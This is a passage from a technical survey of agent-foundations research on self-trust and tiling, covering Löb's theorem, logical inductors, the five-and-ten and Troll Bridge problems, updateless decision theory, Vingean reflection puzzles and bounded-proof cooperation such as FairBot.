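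Even a deadline that keeps moving prevents endless waiting. Suppose the agent on each day n requires the button to be pressed by day f(n). If the agent keeps waiting long enough, one prediction after another that the deadline will be met is false and can be refuted. The probability assigned to the next such prediction then falls, and the agent presses the button.

Discounting also works eventually. Like any discounting agent that relies on estimates, the inductor needs its error to be smaller than the difference between its discount factor and 1. Its error shrinks to 0, so from some day on it prefers to press at once, but the criterion gives no bound on when this happens.

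### Trusting the final opinion

The self-trust theorem applies only to a day that the inductor can calculate, so it doesn't cover the opinion the inductor would reach after thinking forever. An agent without a deadline might prefer to defer to that opinion, which consists of the limit that each price settles to, written P∞(φ). The limit exists because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

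Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor for PA could meet two conditions. PA would have to prove that the limiting price P∞(φ) exists for every φ, and the inductor's price for φ would have to approach its present expectation of P∞(φ).

The first condition is easy to meet by adding a clause that sets all prices to 0 forever if the theorem prover finds a contradiction in PA. The clause never takes effect if PA is consistent, but it lets PA prove that the limit exists whether or not PA is consistent. The second condition then fails even for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. The price of 0 = 0 approaches 1, but PA proves that the limit of this price is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's expectation of the limit therefore approaches the probability it gives to PA's consistency, which stays below 1.

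A commenter proposed that the theorem prover should switch to a different, consistent list of sentences when it finds a contradiction. The commenter later found that a key step of the proof was false and that the construction was probably broken. They also sketched a proof that assuming PA is consistent makes no difference, in the long run, to the probability an inductor expects to assign to a sentence on any computable date. If this sketch is right, the inductor's doubts about consistency affect its trust in its final opinion but not its trust in its opinion on any computable date.

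Even an inductor that trusted its limit could not compute it, because the limit is 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, and no program can separate the two in general. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find a similar difficulty across theories that assign probabilities to sentences in a language containing arithmetic. Several natural proposals lead to probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. The most natural weaker version makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

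## Whether an agent that trusts itself also decides well

Self-trust is not enough for good decisions. A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs, but an agent that acts on them can still put off pressing a button forever. An agent can trust itself too little and reject good options, such as harmless rewrites, or trust itself too much and accept bad ones, such as leaving the button to a later agent. These examples involve successors, but an agent must also reason about itself to predict what its own actions would lead to, and that reasoning can go wrong in a single decision with no successor.

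### Good enough or best

Most of the agents in earlier sections settle for an outcome that is good enough. The suggester-verifier agent takes any action it can prove is at least as good as its fallback, even if another action would be far better. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors of its own design, which approve theirs, and so on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that researchers have mainly studied tiling in agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion.

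Such agents are easier to study because learning more can't undo a proof. Adding axioms to a theory never removes a theorem. Suppose an agent proves that a route reaches the airport before noon. If the original axioms are true, a better-informed successor may find a faster route, but it will never discover that the old one arrives late. The parent only needs its successor's proofs to be right.

Estimates of expected utility go out of date. Suppose the parent agent values taking the train at 70 and a taxi at 60, and a traffic report then raises the taxi to 80. The successor rightly takes the taxi, although the parent had rated the train higher. A parent that maximizes expected utility therefore can't require its successor to act on the parent's present estimates. It has to expect the successor's revised estimates to lead to better choices, before it knows what those estimates will be.

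An agent that settles for a good-enough outcome avoids this problem. But it still has to check the possible actions in some order, and that order can determine whether it trusts its successor.

### Quit, continue or explode

Suppose an endless line of agents, numbered from 0, plays a game in which each agent moves once. Agent n has three options:

- **Continue:** it receives 2⁻ⁿ, and agent n+1 moves next.
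- **Quit:** the game ends, and it receives nothing.
- **Explode:** the game ends with a loss of 10.

Each agent counts its own payment plus everything that later agents receive or lose. If everyone continues, agent 0's total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and agent n's total is 2¹⁻ⁿ, so everyone should continue. But if agent 1 were going to explode, agent 0's total from continuing would be 1 − 10 = −9, so it should quit.

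All the agents reason in PA. Each has a finite list of target utilities and starts with the highest. For each target, it goes through the three actions in some order and checks whether PA proves that each one yields at least the target. It takes the first action that passes.

Suppose every agent's highest target is 3, which is more than any agent can get, and each agent first checks whether PA proves that exploding yields at least 3. Exploding yields −10 and PA proves only true statements, so this check always fails and no agent explodes.

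But agent 0 can't prove this about agent 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so agent 1's first check would succeed and agent 1 would explode. A proof in PA that agent 1 doesn't explode would therefore also prove PA's consistency. So agent 0 can't prove that continuing yields more than −9. When it reaches a target of 0, it finds a proof that quitting yields 0, and it quits. If it had continued, agent 1's first check would have failed and agent 0 would have received 2.

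Now suppose that agent n first checks whether *continuing* yields at least some target slightly below 2¹⁻ⁿ, such as 1.9 for agent 0 and 0.95 for agent 1. Let S be the statement "every agent continues".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. Then, for every n, PA proves that continuing yields agent n the full 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is above its target.
3. So every agent's first check succeeds, and every agent continues.
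4. So if PA proves S, then S is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S. All the agents continue, and agent 0 gets 2. Löb's theorem usually prevents an agent from trusting itself, but here it lets the agents do so. This works because the first check can only lead an agent to continue. The agents would do the right thing even if PA were inconsistent.

Checking quitting before continuing also works, as long as the target is above 0 and no higher than agent n's own payment of 2⁻ⁿ. If PA were inconsistent, the next agent would quit, but agent n would still reach the target with its own payment. The agents quit again if a check for exploding comes before the successful check for continuing.

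So whether these agents trust each other depends on the order in which they check actions, which has nothing to do with how good the actions are. A designer who knew the game could choose a suitable order or remove the option to explode. The κ agent in Fallenstein's game of rewrites had this kind of help, since its program never chose to self-destruct. But the designer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance which action the agent should check last.

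### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and the rules of the problem. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

*If I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars.*

An agent must choose between $5 and $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds a proof of such a statement in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

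Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0 dollars".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find.
2. Then the agent takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

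By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof of it and takes the 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent's theory is consistent and everything it has proved is true, but it still makes the wrong choice. This is the third kind of failure from the first section. The agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the 10, and a logical "if" doesn't express this when the agent won't take it. Agents that use probabilities have the same problem, because conditioning on an action the agent is certain it won't take means dividing by zero.

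One repair is to have the agent look for short proofs first. It then takes the 10, because a very short calculation shows that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world gets more complicated. If we replace the rules with equivalent ones that are much harder to calculate, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Another repair relies on uncertainty, since no agent can be completely sure what its hardware will do. But an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also mislead it about the alternative. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the right path to go badly because it would be malfunctioning,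 but that is no reason to prefer the left path.

A third repair, the "chicken rule", works better. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the 10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists.

This blocks the spurious proof as well. PA proves that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars. If PA also proved that taking the 10 yields 0 dollars, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, which it can't. So the agent finds only the correct comparison and takes the 10.

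### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a problem designed to defeat rules of this sort. An agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay where it is and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the bad reason is an inconsistency in the agent's theory, PA. Crossing therefore yields 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and chooses the action with the highest proven utility. It stays unless it finds a proof that crossing is better.

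PA is consistent, so the agent could cross safely. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We now reason in PA.

1. Suppose C has a proof and the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields more than staying.
3. So PA proves that crossing yields −10 and also that it yields more than 0. It follows that PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by running the agent's program. So PA is inconsistent.
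5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if C has a proof, C is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and the agent refuses to cross.

The agent could defend its refusal to cross by arguing that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge would blow up. Staying is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But it is strange that the agent proves the bridge *would* blow up, when one would expect it to be unsure, because this treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

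A chess player would make a similar mistake by rejecting a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queen and that a bad player would bungle the next three moves.

The mistake becomes more serious when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, staying if tied. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it assigns probability 0. This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

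Suppose again that C has a proof. Then the agent expects −10 if it crosses, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. So C is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, and it stays.

This argument doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is. Even if the explosion lowered the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would turn down a prize of 10. An agent that thought its own reasoning had a small chance of being unsound, and weighed that risk against the prize, would cross.

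Designers therefore face a dilemma over the chicken rule, because an agent without it can find a spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, while an agent that has it can find a different misleading proof at Troll Bridge.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents that can only find proofs of limited length, which answers the objection that the theorem doesn't apply to real agents. A better objection is that the troll is unfair, because it punishes the agent for its reasons rather than its actions. Few real environments behave like this, so failing there might be acceptable. But the example still reveals a flaw in the agent, which is certain of a bad outcome that it has no independent reason to expect.

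### Learning by trying

An agent could try its actions and observe the results instead of relying on proofs about them. In epsilon-exploration, it takes a random action with some small probability ε. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly will sometimes take the 10 this way, and learn that doing so gets it 10 dollars.

*Embedded Agency* explains that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and, the rest of the time, ignore what it learned from exploring. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. This is a version of the chicken rule that uses high confidence in place of proof.

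Another weakness of exploration is that it shows what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when the agent does the same thing as a regular policy. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or might excuse it as a one-off. But if the agent concludes that stealing has good results and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it.

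If the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross, an agent that crosses only when it explores will see the bridge blow up every time. A simple learning program that doesn't reason about itself can still succeed if it starts out optimistic enough, because it will cross on purpose and find that the bridge is safe. Optimism doesn't help an agent that has proved that crossing is bad and gives probability 1 to whatever it proves.

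Agents that use logical inductors might behave even more strangely. Such an agent, if it explores, could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each crossing, and then stop crossing once the theorem prover found the proof that crossing is bad. This argument is only a sketch, and it may depend on how the inductor responds to a newly proved statement.

Another design gives the inductor an explicit formula for the utility of any sequence of actions. The agent can then calculate what it would have earned by acting differently, so it should learn to take the 10 and to cross the bridge. This design also has a limited tiling theorem, which states that in the long run the agent doesn't expect to gain by handing its next k decisions to any other rule whose actions it can quickly calculate in advance.

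The theorem assumes that the agent expects its own choice to be as good as the best specific action it can name, even after up to k steps under the other rule. It also requires k to stay fixed. If k grew over time, the agent would need to trust itself at more and more steps, and small doubts about each step could add up.

These restrictions are severe. Successors worth building do their own reasoning, so the agent usually can't calculate their actions in advance. The formula also avoids the main difficulty of the five-and-ten problem, because the designer has already told the agent what would happen if it acted differently. And it can't properly represent a world in which someone, like the interviewer, predicts the agent's actions.

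### Successors that sometimes fail

Another approach is to assume that successors make mistakes at a known rate. For example, a successor might be more likely to choose better actions but not always choose the best one. There is then always some chance that the successor won't press the button, so pressing it now seems better than waiting.

Whether an agent that trusts itself also decides well depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed, which is worth 1 whether it or a successor does it. If there is only one successor, with a 99% chance of pressing, then waiting is worth 0.99 and the agent should press now. But if there are endlessly many successors, each independently with a 50% chance of pressing, the chance that the first ten all fail is about 0.1%, and the chance that nobody ever presses is 0. Without discounting, waiting is therefore worth 1, the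 same as pressing now.

In the endless case, then, acting now isn't better than waiting. The agents avoid waiting forever only because they choose partly at random, so one of them will eventually press the button.

Acting now is strictly better if a mistake can do permanent damage. If each handover has a 1% chance of ending the line of agents before anyone presses, waiting is worth at most 0.99. This amounts to the discounting for a real risk discussed in an earlier section, and it has the same limits. So far the proposal is only an idea for a model, with no theorem.

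### Planning one step at a time

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies an agent that predicts its own future actions the same way it predicts the rest of the world. A reflective oracle makes these predictions possible. At each step, the agent predicts what it and the world will do after each available action, then chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. This is a form of evidential decision theory because the agent uses its own action as evidence about what will follow.

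An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it won't always act as planned. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans all its future actions will keep going back into these rooms, because it always plans to behave properly there. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves in these rooms and stay out.

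The disadvantage appears in another of Wyeth's examples, "sink or swim". An agent on an island wants to reach a neighbouring one. It is an excellent swimmer, so the best plan is to jump in and swim across. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it would choose to swim, it may never jump, so it never finds out whether it would have swum.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem. Wyeth assumed a deterministic environment and an agent that is almost certain how the environment works and almost certain that it will keep following its own decision rule, and concluded that the agent's behaviour is almost optimal. But Wyeth has since added a note saying that the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

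A simplified version of sink or swim, with made-up numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose staying on the island is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. The agent gives 99.9% probability to the hypothesis that it follows its decision rule, which keeps it on the island, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that it is malfunctioning and will jump in and sink.

To evaluate jumping, the agent considers what to expect given that it jumps. This rules out the first hypothesis, under which it doesn't jump, and leaves only the second. Jumping therefore looks worth 0, and the agent stays on the island. Its 99.9% confidence that it follows its rule is justified, and raising that confidence to 99.9999% wouldn't change its decision.

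This is the five-and-ten problem again, with probabilities in place of proofs. Wyeth notes that an agent with the right kind of reflective oracle never gives a finite history a probability of exactly 0, so it never divides by zero. But a very small probability can cause nearly the same trouble, as the example shows. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem.

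### When a maximizer leaves itself alone

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski uses tiling to test whether a decision theory is coherent, and says that most existing theories fail the test.

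Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem shows how a maximizer can fail. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 45 dollars on average. After heads, paying only loses 10 dollars, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays.

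Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict by having the agent judge each action with the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues prove results for two versions of the theory.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, fixing a response to every possible observation. If a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, because another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. But this agent settles everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues therefore find the result unsatisfying, as it leaves out the Vingean principle.

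In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for two greens, 5 dollars for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, red is worth 4 dollars on average and green 2. It may therefore choose red both times and get half of what two greens would pay, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

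The main theorem for this version rules out such failures by assumption. It assumes the following:

- A self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further self-modification.
- Forcing a response in this way is worth exactly as much as choosing it without being forced.
- The agent knows that its later choice will follow its decision rule, though it may not know what the choice will be.
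- The agent is certain that its later choice will also fit well with the best choice it can make now.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as if it could pick the best combination of present and later actions itself.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a later response can do no better than the best combination of a present and a later action, and the agent already expects to do at least that well if it leaves its later self alone.

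Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The earlier *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* relied on foresight more openly, since its agent had to emulate every policy it considered.

The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. Demski and colleagues hope to base a more realistic version on logical inductors, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would keep using them. They conjecture that extra conditions on the inductor would solve this problem.

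Even a perfect theorem of this kind wouldn't show that the agent decides well. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem wrongly believes that it would get nothing if it took the 10. By the second assumption, it must also believe that it would get nothing if it rewrote itself to take the 10, so it sees no reason to change and keeps taking the 5. This agent trusts itself completely in the sense that Demski and colleagues define.

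### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor returns to agents that use proofs. In his example, a program must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some other program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that follows from its choices.

Under the obvious definition, a program is "good" if every program in every such chain takes the chocolate. Suppose a program accepts a successor only if its theory T proves that the successor is good. To approve itself, the program would have to prove that if T proves any program good, then that program is good, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

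Payor's solution is to change the definition:

*A program is acceptable if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is acceptable.*

This definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, so we can construct it using the diagonal lemma. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is acceptable. This is what the definition requires, so T can easily prove that the program is acceptable. The program can therefore accept a copy of itself.

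The program's designers can conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate only if they believe that T is sound, but the program itself doesn't need to believe this.

Payor calls the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts others whenever T proves *that T proves* that they are acceptable. If T is sound, this successor is harmless, because whenever T proves that a proof exists, one does. But T can't prove this in general, so it can't prove that the successor is acceptable.

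The method can also fail for goals that the agent can postpone. Payor considers only the chocolate, which every program must take when asked. A similar definition for the button problem would call a program acceptable if it either presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves to be acceptable. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself is then acceptable if and only if T proves that it is acceptable. The claim that it is acceptable is therefore Henkin's sentence from the first section, so T proves it. An agent that relied on this definition could hand the button to a program that will never press it.

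## Self-reference problems that remain when the future is finite

A deadline or time discounting would stop an agent from repeatedly leaving the button for a copy of itself to press. Other problems of self-trust involve no delay, so the length of the agent's future makes no difference to them. For example, an agent may need to rely on something it proved last week, or on a copy of itself in the next room.

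Abram Demski described three such problems in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, and credited the ideas to the workshop it summarizes. The κ agent and the consistency waterfall already solved both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, so their remaining flaws were hard to identify, and the new problems were meant to show them. The first two test naturalistic trust, which means giving the conclusions of an identical reasoner outside oneself the same weight as one's own.

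### The notebook

An agent whose memory is nearly full keeps a notebook. It proves a difficult theorem φ, writes down φ without the proof, and forgets the proof. A week later it needs φ again and finds the entry. It knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it concludes □φ. But without the reflection schema it can't go from □φ to φ, so it has to prove φ again.

A designer could program the agent to treat its own memory as true. If the agent later considered changing that program, that would be a decision about its future self, and the earlier solutions might apply. But the notebook is an object in the world, and the agent has to reason about how the entry got there. Discounting doesn't help, because φ could be a statement about prime numbers that has nothing to do with the future.

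Löb's theorem allows the agent's theory T to prove □φ → φ here, because φ is a theorem of T. But the proof of Löb's theorem turns any proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ. If this conversion adds little length, a short proof that the notebook is right about φ would give a short proof of φ itself, and the agent would hardly need the notebook. Levine lists how much length the conversion can add as an open problem.

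On the waterfall, each theory trusts the next, weaker one, but relying on an old notebook entry requires a weaker theory to trust a stronger one. Suppose the agent wrote the entry when it reasoned in T₄ and has since rewritten itself to use T₅. T₄ proves that T₅ is consistent, so if T₅ also trusted T₄, the two theories would form the kind of circle that Gödel's second theorem forbids. The agent may also be unable to prove the entry again in T₅. For example, the entry could be "T₅ is consistent", which is true and provable in T₄ but not in T₅.

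The κ agent does better. If it reads a theorem φ of ordinary arithmetic in its notebook, it can conclude "if κ > 0, then φ". That is enough in Fallenstein's game of rewrites, because every program is safe for 0 steps and the agent therefore needs φ only when κ > 0. But if the entry mentions κ, as in "this program is safe for κ steps", the agent can conclude only that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps, one fewer than it needs.

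### A copy in the next room

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a long computation. It sees an identical copy of itself take action a in a situation that is the same in every relevant way. It can prove that the copy only takes actions the copy has proved safe. Copying the choice would save the agent the computation and seems justified.

The agents in earlier sections can't do this. A waterfall agent at T₄ could copy a successor at T₅, if the two ever existed at the same time, but it couldn't copy another agent at T₄. The κ agent again loses a step, because when its copy has proved that a is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude only that a is safe for κ − 1 steps.

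A reader's comment on Demski's post argues that an agent *should* fail this test. Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent that the agent is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. The same reasoning would lead the agent to take any action the predictor named, however dangerous. The commenter concludes that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have checked that the action is safe.

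Two copies that watch each other could make the same mistake as the button agents if each takes action a because the other does and neither has checked it. The button agents passed their task along an endless line, which a finite future would cut short. These two pass the job of checking the action back and forth in a single moment, so shortening the future can't help.

Demski accepted the objection and changed the problem. The agent now knows that its copy decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation goes back to a copy that did. This removes the circle, but the agent still can't imitate its copy, because it knows only □(a is safe). The commenter is right that imitation needs a restriction, but the Löbian obstacle blocks imitation even when the agent knows that a copy has done the checking.

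### An agent that inspects its own code

The third problem, which Demski calls the AI suicide problem, arises even if the agent runs for only two days. Suppose the agent must prove that whatever it does is safe. Today it reads its own code and considers whether to leave itself switched on. Tomorrow it will act on proofs in T, so to show that tomorrow's actions will be safe, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. It can't do that, but it can prove that a machine that is switched off does nothing, so it shuts itself down.

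A finite future helps here if the agent knows how long it will run. An agent that will run for two days can use T₁ of the ladder today and T₀ tomorrow, and one that will run for a hundred days can start at T₉₉. But such an agent has to switch to a weaker theory every day. A waterfall agent never runs out of theories, but it too can approve only a modified version of itself, so it would want to rewrite itself every time it looked at its own code. The κ agent can approve its own code unchanged, as an earlier section showed.

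### Acting on "provably φ"

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers an agent that may take a certain action once it has proved some statement φ. The agent builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports when it has proved φ. When the report comes, the agent can't act on it. It can only ask for the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass.

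The agent can have the same trouble on its own. It might find a short proof that φ has a proof, even though the proof of φ itself is too long for anyone to write out.

A simple remedy is to change the rule for acting. If φ permits an action, then so do □φ, □□φ and so on. The agent still can't conclude φ from □φ. Its theory stays the same, so the change doesn't make the theory inconsistent.

This solves the notebook problem. When the agent reads an entry, it adds a box, because it knows only that it proved what it wrote. If it writes □φ and reads it a month later, it has □□φ. The extra boxes make no difference when it acts. It can also combine entries with different numbers of boxes, because fact P3 from the first section (□A → □□A) lets it add boxes to the entry with fewer.

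The rule is safe if T proves no false Σ1 statements. Both □φ and □□φ are Σ1, so if T proves □□φ, then □□φ is true, which means T proves □φ. By the same reasoning, □φ is true, so T proves φ. The agent therefore acts only on statements it could in principle have proved directly.

An agent that uses this rule needs more than a consistent theory. The theory W from the first section is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every statement has a proof in W. An agent that used W with this rule could take any action.

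The new rule fails on the imitation problem. The copy also ignores boxes, so it may have acted on "a is safe" with any number of boxes in front. The agent sees only the action, so it can prove that the copy relied on *some* number of boxes, but not which number. The rule doesn't permit the agent to act on that proof, because it applies only to statements with a particular number of boxes.

Limiting how many boxes an agent may ignore doesn't help either. Suppose the limit is ten. The agent can use P3 to bring the copy's statement up to ten boxes, whatever number it started with. But the agent knows only that the copy proved this statement, which adds an eleventh box. So, as with the ladder of theories, an agent that ignores eleven boxes can imitate one that ignores ten, but no agent can imitate its exact copy.

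Weaver describes a simpler failure, suggested by Cameron Freer. Suppose the agent proves "φ or □φ". Either half would permit the action, but the agent can't tell which half is true, and the whole statement isn't on its list.

Deleting every box would also be a mistake. PA proves a form of Gödel's second theorem, "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

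Weaver's own solution adds a predicate, "assertible", to the language. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular theory. One axiom is that if φ is true, then φ is assertible. The reverse is not an axiom. Weaver also gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It remains consistent because it can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

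The agent may now act on φ if it proves that φ is assertible. This lets it rely on the assistant's report, because whatever the assistant proves is assertible. It can also act on "φ or □φ", because φ is assertible in either case. But if the agent sees only a copy's actions, it still doesn't know how many layers of "it is assertible that" the copy relied on. An assistant avoids this problem by reporting exactly which statement it proved.

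### Thinking without acting

Letting the second agent act for itself is harder, because the first agent must then approve its judgements in advance. Weaver suggests avoiding this by having the second agent only prove theorems and report them, while the first agent decides what to do. A self-modifying agent could do the same by rewriting only the parts of its code that search for proofs.

This design is reasonable for some purposes and resembles Amin's gate, which the system can't replace. But the part that acts never improves, and it has to be available for every decision, so an agent couldn't use this method to send a successor somewhere out of contact.

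If the second agent has to act, Weaver offers a chain of agents that use the same theory but follow different rules. Agent 1 may act if it can prove that, if it acts, the goal is assertible with c₁ layers. Agent 2 needs the same kind of proof with c₂ layers, and so on, where each number is one more than the next. Each agent can therefore approve the next, whose standard is stricter by one layer. With ten agents, the numbers could be 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. An endless chain needs a c₁ from which one can subtract 1 forever, and no ordinary number allows this. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard".

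### Limits on the length of proofs

A version of Löb's theorem holds even for agents that read only short proofs. Suppose an agent reads proofs of up to a million symbols. For any φ, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most a million symbols, then φ" by checking every string of that length or less. But a proof that includes this check is far longer than a million symbols, so the agent couldn't read it.

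There may be shorter arguments, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) shows that they can't always be short enough. Its example is essentially a program that searches all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that the program itself will output 1. It outputs 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise.

If T is sound, the search must fail, because any proof it found would prove something false. So the program outputs 1, but T has no proof of this with k symbols or fewer. Adding a few lines to a proof that the search fails would prove that the program outputs 1, so a proof that the search fails can't be much shorter than k symbols either. An agent with a limit of k therefore can't count on proving that its own searches fail.

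The agent would especially like to know that no proof in T with n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. T can prove this for each n. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result that such a proof must have at least nᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. To their knowledge, nobody has settled whether about n symbols would be enough.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which concerns arguments that cover every limit at once. Let □ₘφ mean "φ has a proof of at most m symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit that grows fast enough with k.

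*If T proves "for every k, if □_{f(k)} p(k), then p(k)", then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k above K, p(k)".*

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof gets when T verifies it. Critch expects verification to lengthen a proof by at most a constant factor in practical systems. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The proof follows the twelve lines of Löb's proof from the first section, with a limit on proof length added to every box. The self-referential sentence becomes L(k), "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g is a smaller limit than f. Some steps make the proofs longer, so for small k they may exceed the limit. But the main argument covers all k at once, so its length doesn't depend on k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing in the number, and a million takes just 20 binary digits.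 The limits grow faster than the number of digits in k, so the proofs fit within them once k is large enough. Limiting the agent's computation therefore doesn't remove the effect.

Critch's main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

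When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the two programs cooperate if their search limit k is large enough, although one would expect both searches to fail because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for every k, so by Critch's theorem p(k) is true for all large enough k.

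The two FairBots depend on each other in a circle, like two agents that imitate each other. The FairBots' circle is harmless because "both cooperate" is a statement about their own choices, which they make true by cooperating. A dangerous action, however, doesn't become safe because both agents take it.

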